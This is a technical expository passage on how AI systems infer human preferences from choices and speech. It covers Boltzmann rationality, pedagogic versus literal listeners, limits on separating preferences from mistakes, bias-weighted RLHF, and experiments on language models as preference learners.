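A person who knows that someone is learning from her may deliberately act differently than usual to make her preferences clearer. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that has to learn whether it may walk on the grass, when the pavement is already known to be allowed. If the grass is allowed too, someone who is just going somewhere takes each route half the time, but someone who wants to teach the robot always crosses the grass.

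Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed, then sees her walk on the pavement. The probability should fall to one third if she was just going somewhere, and to zero if she was teaching. A robot that wrongly assumes she was teaching can therefore rule out the truth after one walk.

Milli and Dragan call the two kinds of people *literal* and *pedagogic*, and use the same names for robots that expect them. Their literal robot assumes that people follow a Boltzmann model, so it does reason about why they act as they do, unlike the literal listener of the earlier sections. If U is the payoff that a person and a robot share, then

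U(teacher, pedagogic robot) ≥ U(teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, literal robot) ≥ U(non-teacher, pedagogic robot)

The first step holds because the pedagogic robot responds to a teacher as well as possible. The second holds because a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a non-teacher would. The third holds because the literal robot responds as well as possible to a non-teacher. The second pair therefore does at least as well as the last, so mistaking a teacher for a non-teacher is never worse than the reverse. A designer still needs to know how common teachers are, since a pedagogic robot is the better choice if nearly everyone teaches.

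They tested this on demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, who walked across a grid where each of three tile colours was either safe or took away points. Some played only for themselves, while others, the teachers, knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. Each robot had to work out which of eight reward functions was correct. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with non-teachers than the literal robot did with teachers. But even with teachers, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, although that difference was not significant.

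One reason is that people differ in how much they teach. The teaching model was the better description of only 70 per cent of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop was too small to explain the results with real people, so the teaching model must have been wrong in other ways too. A mixed model predicted people's behaviour much better, but giving it to the pedagogic robot did not improve the robot's inferences.

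Milli and Dragan show that a better model of what people do can lead to worse conclusions about what they want. In a version of their example with flights, JetBlue fans make three of nine requests, asking for "JetBlue" twice and "something nice" once. Bargain hunters make the other six, asking for "something nice" twice and "the cheapest" four times.

In the first model, both groups use "something nice" a third of the time, which is exactly right. In the second, bargain hunters use it two thirds of the time, which makes the nine requests a quarter as likely as they are under the first. Suppose the listener initially assumes that the two groups are equally common. When the listener hears "something nice", the first model gives even odds, and the second gives two-to-one odds that the speaker is a bargain hunter. Two of the three people who said it were bargain hunters, so the second model does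 better overall.

It does better only because its error cancels out an error in the prior. There were twice as many bargain hunters as fans, and with a prior that reflects this, the first model does better. Improving one part of a listener can therefore make its inferences worse until the other parts are also right.

These results may not carry over to speech, because people have more reason to inform when they talk than when they walk across a grid. In the mushroom experiment, pragmatic listeners did outperform the literal one on average.

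### Can behaviour alone separate preferences from mistakes?

To correct for a speaker's bias, a listener has to find out what the bias is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a listener can't do this from behaviour alone. They split a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward function into actions. The observer sees only the actions. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

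Even then, many combinations fit. Here are four explanations for why a traveller always asks for the first flight on a site that sorts by price.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Low fares | She always picks the best flight |
| High fares | She always picks the worst flight |
| Nothing in particular | She takes the first flight |
| JetBlue above all | She takes the first flight |

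Shuffling the list would distinguish the first two explanations from the last two. Nothing she does can distinguish the first from the second, because always picking the worst flight by one standard is the same as always picking the best by the opposite standard.

The Boltzmann model has the same problem. With β = 5 and weights (1, 0.5), it makes the same predictions as with β = −5 and weights (−1, −0.5), because the product of β and the weights is the same. Designers exclude the second possibility by requiring β to be positive, a sensible assumption that her choices can't confirm. The ambiguity about sign matters more than the ambiguity about scale, because changing the sign of the weights reverses the order of her preferences.

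Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit the data equally well, does not rule out wrong explanations here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any such program already contains enough to work out what the person does. A few more lines can turn it into a description of someone who behaves the same way but wants nothing, or someone who gets a point for doing whatever she does. These empty explanations are therefore always among the simplest. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds only two minus signs, so simplicity can't rule that out either.

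They also argue that a sensible explanation would be longer than the empty ones, because it would have to record how strong each bias is and when it appears. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for chocolate more than what they would pay for wine. The claim that the sensible explanation would be longer is a conjecture. The rest of the argument depends on the programming language, since the sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language.

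Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. People constantly attribute preferences and mistakes to each other and often agree on them, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation. The practical question is how few assumptions a listener needs.

Quite weak assumptions can be enough to recover someone's preferences. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers and Echenique, 2019) gives conditions under which an analyst can do this from choices between two options as the number of choices grows, without specifying how the person makes mistakes. The main condition, *local strictness*, is that whenever she likes one option at least as much as another, she strictly prefers some option very close to the first over some option very close to the second. This rules out broad regions of indifference. But no such method could work for people who usually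 pick the worse option, because their choices look like those of people with the opposite tastes.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. They first assume only that her average loss compared with the best fixed choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which option is best for her by guessing that it is her latest choice, but can't learn how she ranks the others, because she may stop choosing them. They then assume instead that she follows a softmax and that her estimates of the rewards converge to the true ones. In that case the observer can recover all the rewards from how often she picks each option, given β and a fixed total for the rewards. The first assumption excludes the traveller who always takes the first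 flight, since her loss never shrinks.

The argument concerns behaviour alone, so other evidence can help. In the flight game, Lin and colleagues gave each customer her weights, so they could learn how people with known preferences describe them. This assumes that people talk about assigned preferences as they would about their own. An agent could also ask the traveller whether she noticed the JetBlue flight. Her answer is more behaviour to interpret, but it seems reasonable to trust a considered answer more than a hasty request. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against relying too heavily on such answers, because people's judgments of their own rationality can change. In one study they cite, some participants revised their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

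### Changing β from one choice to the next

In May 2026, a team proposed a way to deal with biased feedback without modelling each bias. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model using people's comparisons of its answers. A *reward model* learns to score answers from these comparisons, usually with the same β for all of them. Horter and colleagues ask another language model to judge how likely it is that each comparison reflects a cognitive bias, and use its score, D, to set β for that comparison:

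β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D)))

Here t is the score at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In their main experiment, t was 0.4 and k was 30, so β drops from 0.95 to 0.05 as D rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The reward model therefore learns almost nothing from comparisons that the judge rates as biased.

Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to trigger biases. In one well-known problem, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, which can't be more likely than the first. The researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question, then simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

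| Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
| β = 1 for every comparison | 1.8% |
| β set for each comparison | 67.6% |

Fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, as expected, because changing a fixed β only rescales the rewards, and most of the labels favoured the biased answer. The new method still gave 53.5 per cent correct answers when the biased labels outnumbered the correct ones by five to one. On a smaller set of only 21 questions, it got 49.2 per cent right, compared with about 10 per cent for a fixed β, but the improvement over the untrained model was not significant.

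How much the method helps depends on how accurately the judge recognises the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, training with the new method instead of a fixed β raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also corrected the judge using 20 labelled examples of each bias, reversing its scores where it was systematically wrong.

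The method uses β to weight each comparison, not to describe how people choose. Suppose the correct answer is worth 2 points more than the biased one, and β is 1 if the annotator picks the correct answer and 0 if she picks the biased one. The softmax then gives the two choices probabilities of 0.88 and 0.5, which add up to more than one. Because β stays between 0 and 1, the method can ignore a biased choice but can't learn from it, whereas an observer with a correct model of the bias could. If every annotator had chosen the biased answer, a perfect judge would have left the reward model with almost nothing to learn from.

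A booking agent's harder problem is deciding which requests are biased. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheap flight at the top of the list nine times and for JetBlue once. With β = 1 throughout, the agent ends up with a credence of 0.03 in θ1. If a judge marks the nine requests as products of habit and the agent all but ignores them, its credence in θ1 is 0.63. That is an improvement if she is a θ1 traveller who rarely reads past the first line. But if she is a bargain hunter who once asked for the wrong flight by mistake, the agent is now relying mostly on that mistake and neglecting nine requests that reflected her preferences.

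Horter and colleagues tried scoring the question instead of the annotator's choice, which would have avoided this problem, but the method then did no better than a fixed β. They acknowledge that overriding people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but say they do so only where psychologists have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence is fairly convincing for the Linda problem, which has a right answer. It is less convincing for a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight, because that request is a mistake only if the traveller wanted something else.

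## Do language models used as listeners assume too much rationality?

A designer can build a listener from a language model in two ways. The first is to keep the explicit Bayesian calculation and use the language model only to estimate how likely a speaker is to use certain words. The assumption about the speaker's rationality then stays outside the language model, where the designer can inspect and change it. The second is to give the language model a record of what a person has said or chosen and have it infer her preferences. Nobody sets a rationality parameter, so researchers have to estimate the assumed level of rationality from the model's answers.

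### An instruction as part of a plan

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) takes the first approach. Its system, CLIPS, controls a robot that helps a person without being told her goal. In one test environment, the two move around a grid where each door opens only with a key of the same colour, and the person wants one of four gems. She might ask, "Can you pass me the red key?" when the grid has three red keys.

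CLIPS assumes that the person first works out a plan for both of them. The chance that the plan includes a joint action a in situation s follows a Boltzmann distribution:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(−β Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the expected cost of reaching the goal after that action, so cheaper actions are more likely. At each step she speaks with a fixed probability. To speak, she looks some way ahead in the plan, picks out the actions worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and turns a random selection of them into a command, c. A language model that has seen a few commands paired with English sentences then supplies the probability that she would express this command in the words the robot heard. The robot can't observe the command, so it adds up the possibilities:

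P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

It multiplies the result by the probability of her movements, repeats this for each goal, and applies Bayes' rule. It doesn't treat its own actions as evidence, because otherwise a robot that had stood still so far might conclude that she was pursuing a goal that didn't need its help.

Suppose she wants either the red gem, for which the robot must bring two red keys, or the blue gem, for which it must bring a blue key. If she wants the red gem, she is equally likely to ask for the first red key, the second, or both. Say the language model gives "Can you pass me the red key?" a probability of 0.02 for either single red key, 0.002 for both, and 0.00002 for the blue key. The request then has a probability of (0.02 + 0.02 + 0.002) / 3 = 0.014 if she wants the red gem, so it favours that gem by 700 to 1. The robot can also infer that she will need a second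 red key. In a similar test case, CLIPS fetched both keys.

But suppose she has just taken two steps towards the blue gem. Each step cost 2 units less than the alternative if she wants the blue gem, and 2 units more if she wants the red one. At β = 1, the steps favour the blue gem by 55 to 1, so the red gem is still more likely by about 13 to 1. At β = 2, they favour the blue gem by about 3,000 to 1, which outweighs her words. The rationality parameter therefore affects how the robot resolves a conflict between what she does and what she says.

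Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat β as unknown. They give it a Gamma prior, which spreads the robot's belief over positive values, and the robot updates its beliefs about β and the goal together. It can do this because the goal is unknown in these tasks but the scale of the action costs is known.

CLIPS has no β_S. Its speaker mentions a random selection of the relevant actions, whether or not they are the most informative, and the allowance for odd wording depends on the language model's probabilities. If the probability of the request given the blue key were 0.0002, ten times as high as before, her words would favour the red gem by only 70 to 1. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, because their probabilities are more spread out. A designer who switched to a model with more concentrated probabilities would assume a more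 exact speaker, perhaps without noticing.

On 30 problems in the grid, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. It scored 0.55 with only the instruction and 0.31 with only the person's movements. GPT-4V, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 0.29 when given a picture and the instruction. One hundred people who judged the same kinds of scene averaged 0.67, and their guesses about the goal correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93.

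These results provide little evidence about whether CLIPS assumes the right amount of noise. The researchers designed the problems, including what the person does and says, so the instructions don't include real users' mistakes. The human participants were onlookers. Their agreement with CLIPS shows that it interprets an instruction much as people would, but not whether speakers are as reliable as CLIPS or the participants assume.

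### Confidence in place of a speaker model

CLIPS can calculate the probability of an utterance because its commands come from a limited list. Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, consider it infeasible to model how people would produce unrestricted speech from their preferences. Their robot learns from someone who corrects it by hand and explains why. For example, a passenger might turn the wheel of a semi-autonomous car and say, "Stay away from the cones!"

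QuickLAP makes two calls to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model. The first decides which features the remark is about. The second suggests how far to shift the weight on each feature, μ, and gives a confidence between 0 and 1, m. The system treats the suggested shift as a noisy measurement of the difference between the weights the person wants and the robot's current ones. The noise has variance

σ² = k² × ((1 − m) / m)²

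where k is a constant. (The real formula adds a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero.) For the steering, QuickLAP uses a Boltzmann model with a penalty for effort and no separate β. Combining the two gives the change in each weight:

change = (σ² × Δ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

Here Δ is how much the steering changed the feature. Λ is about 1 if the remark concerns the feature and about a million if it doesn't, so a feature she wasn't talking about barely changes. Suppose the steering raised the car's score for keeping clear of cones by 0.4, GPT-4o suggests a shift of 2, and k is 1.

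| Confidence in the suggestion | Share of it that QuickLAP adopts | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.20 |
| 0.9 | 99% | 1.98 |

The confidence score partly fills the role of β_S in a speaker model, since it sets how strongly the robot responds to the passenger's words. But GPT-4o is asked how confident it is in the shift it suggests, which depends mainly on how specific the remark is. A remark that is clear but wrong could therefore get a high score. QuickLAP has no parameter like β for how rationally the passenger chooses her words.

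Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the suggested shifts are right on average and that the confidence values reflect the shifts' real uncertainty. They acknowledge that calibrating language models is an open problem, and suggest checking the assumption by perturbing the confidence values. The system may also count some evidence twice, because GPT-4o gets information on how the steering changed each feature before it suggests a shift, and the formula then adds the steering again. This would be hard to fix by removing that information, because the suggestions got much worse without it, especially for vague remarks like "Be careful."

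In driving simulations, the average error in the weights was 0.51 when the car learned from steering alone. With QuickLAP, the error was 0.28 when the simulated passenger said "Be careful" and 0.17 when she said "Steer clear of the cone." Using GPT-4o's suggestions without the steering term in the formula worked about as well.

That changed with real speech. Abi Nader and colleagues showed 15 people how a car should drive, then had them correct it with a steering wheel and their own words. The full system now made significantly smaller errors than a system using only the steering or only the suggestions (p = 0.040 and p = 0.015). People said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the car's features. One person told the robot to stay away from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it, and the combined update kept the robot from learning the wrong preference.

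### Predicting what people will choose

When a language model does the whole inference itself, one way to uncover its assumptions is to ask it to predict people's choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, using 9,831 problems that each offered two gambles, such as a sure 5 dollars or an even chance of 10. For each problem, at least 15 people had each chosen five times. The benchmark for a rational choice was the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the one that pays more on average.

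The table gives the correlations when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Predictor | Correlation with the higher-value gamble | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| People's actual choices | 0.48 | – |

The squared errors in the paper suggest that these comparisons treat each answer as either A or B. If so, GPT-4o predicted the higher-value gamble in about 97 per cent of problems, while most people chose it in only about 74 per cent. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions were less rational and closer to people's actual choices.

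Without written reasoning, the models' answers were less rational but not much closer to people's choices. The correlation of GPT-4-Turbo's answers with the higher-value gamble fell from 0.93 to 0.41, and with people's choices from 0.64 to 0.60. The best explanation Liu and colleagues found was that the model sometimes treated people as rational and sometimes ignored the probabilities.

These models seem to miss a consistent pattern in people's choices, rather than assume too high a β. If people followed a softmax over expected value, most of them would choose the higher-value gamble at any positive β, except in a few near ties, because random slips largely cancel out over 75 or more answers. The problems where the majority chose the other gamble therefore point to something systematic, such as the well-known tendency to avoid risk when a gain is likely and seek it when a gain is improbable.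 Lowering β would make the predictions less confident, but they would still favor the higher-value gamble in these problems.

Choosing an option with a lower expected value isn't always a mistake. Someone who takes a sure 5 dollars over a 50% chance of 11 dollars gives up half a dollar on average, and she may be happy to do so for certainty. A language model that predicts she'll gamble could be wrong about what she wants rather than about how carefully she pursues it. A booking agent would make the same kind of error if it assumed that a traveller wanted the shortest expected journey, when she would accept a longer one to avoid a risky connection.

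### Inferring preferences from someone else's choice

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse inference, from choices to preferences, which is closer to what a listener does. They adapted an experiment by Jern and colleagues in which people saw 47 choices between bundles of sweets and ranked them by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular sweet, X. Choosing X over a bundle of two other sweets, for example, suggests a stronger liking than choosing it over one other sweet. Liu and colleagues had the language models compare the choices two at a time and built a ranking from the answers.

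When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the human ranking and 0.95 with a rational model's. The human ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the rational model's. When the bundles contained electric shocks instead of sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87, and its correlation with the better of two rational models fell to 0.74. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models, like people, interpret others' choices as if the choosers were rational.

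That doesn't show that the models assume too much rationality. The "rational" model in this comparison is a softmax with β = 1, so it allows for mistakes. A ranking also gives little information about how strongly the language model updates its beliefs. Listeners that assume β̂ = 1 and β̂ = 5 will both treat choosing X over two sweets as better evidence than choosing it over one, but the listener that assumes β̂ = 5 will be much surer of its conclusion. The chooser's true preferences were also unknown, so the experiment could measure agreement with people but not accuracy.

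The agreement could still mislead a designer, because if users read each other's choices as rational, a listener that does the same will seem sensible to them even when it misreads what they want. Liu and colleagues propose treating agreement with people's expectations and with their behaviour as separate aims. They ran these inference tests in April and May 2024, so the results describe the models of that time.

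### Learning from a user who never slips

Neither of those tasks required a language model to learn about one person over time. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this ability with a simplified version of the flight task by Lin and colleagues. A simulated user has one of 624 sets of preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and learns which one the user picked. The user never describes her preferences in her own words, so the results are about learning from choices rather than from free speech.

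The researchers compared language models with a Bayesian Assistant, a program that starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely. After each round, it checks whether each set is compatible with the user's choice. This amounts to assuming β̂ = infinity, which is correct here because the simulated users always pick their best flight.

They then fine-tuned three smaller models, training them further on examples of the task. One version learned from an assistant that always recommended the right flight, and another from the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses in early rounds. The table shows how often each assistant chose the right flight from new sets of three, where chance is 33 per cent.

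| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, before fine-tuning | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after learning from correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after learning from Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

A listener that overestimates β reacts too strongly to each choice. Most of the original models had nearly the opposite problem, hardly improving after the first choice. Giving them 30 rounds or asking them to reason step by step made no meaningful difference. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. That looks more like an overly strong prior than a high β̂, though accuracy scores alone can't show which it is.

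The fine-tuned models also did better at recommending hotels and at a shopping task with real products, where an exact Bayesian model is hard to write. But they may have learned the teacher's assumptions. All of the teacher's users made no mistakes, whereas a real shopper may click on the wrong product.

### Beliefs or just good choices?

A model could imitate the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations without forming any beliefs about the user. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* examines whether the same fine-tuned models do this, focusing mainly on the two versions of Gemma. The version trained with the Bayesian teacher matched the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the version trained on correct answers.

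The researchers first looked for beliefs inside the models using *linear probes*, simple formulas for reading a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered estimates of the user's preferences from both fine-tuned versions, and more accurately from the one with the Bayesian teacher. This doesn't show that the models used those estimates, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output.

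They therefore changed the models' internal activity to match a different belief, for example that the user strongly prefers low fares. A model that relies on its beliefs should then change its recommendation when the Bayesian Assistant would, and otherwise keep it. On a score that weighted both cases equally, the model with the Bayesian teacher got 0.77, while the other version got 0.52, close to chance. The belief isn't stored in any one place, since the edit only worked when it covered many positions and eight layers of the network.

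In a final test, the researchers calculated the best recommendation directly from the beliefs they had decoded from each model. For the model with the Bayesian teacher, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 0.84 to 0.86, so its recommendations already made good use of those beliefs. For the other model, agreement rose from 0.69 to 0.78. The Bayesian teacher therefore seems to have improved both the model's beliefs and how well it acted on them, although the model still fell short of the explicit calculation.

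The paper also uses a parameter called β, but it sets the noise in the assistant's recommendations rather than in the user's choices. Given its beliefs, the assistant recommends each flight with probability proportional to exp(β × expected reward). At β = 1, the Bayesian Assistant gave its top flight an average probability of 0.46, while the fine-tuned models gave theirs more than 0.7. Setting β to 4 brought the Bayesian Assistant closest to the fine-tuned models. The models therefore favor their top flight more strongly than the β = 1 assistant does, but we can't infer from this how reliable they assume users are, because the same beliefs can produce a strong or weak preference for the top flight, depending on β.

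The better evidence on that point comes from tests in which the simulated user made some choices at random. The Bayesian Assistant picked her preferred flight in the fifth round 81 per cent of the time when none of her choices were random, 68 per cent when one was, and 42 per cent when three were. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because a random choice carries no information about her preferences. The rest would come from treating random choices as deliberate.

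The fine-tuned models may have relied on users' choices even more than their teacher, the Bayesian Assistant, did. When some choices were random, the beliefs that the researchers decoded from the models with probes were more confident than the Bayesian Assistant's. The two matched much better after the researchers flattened the decoded beliefs enough to turn a probability of 0.9 for one of two possibilities into about 0.6. But they suspect that the probes caused some of this overconfidence, because they had trained the probes only on users who never chose at random.

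A more direct test would be to fine-tune one model to imitate a teacher that assumes a perfect user and another to imitate a teacher that assumes a finite β, then show both models the same mistaken choice. If the second model changed its recommendations less, its teacher's assumption about noise would have carried over to it. The same method could work for spoken requests, but the teacher would need a model of how people with different preferences talk, like the one Lin and colleagues built for the original flight task.
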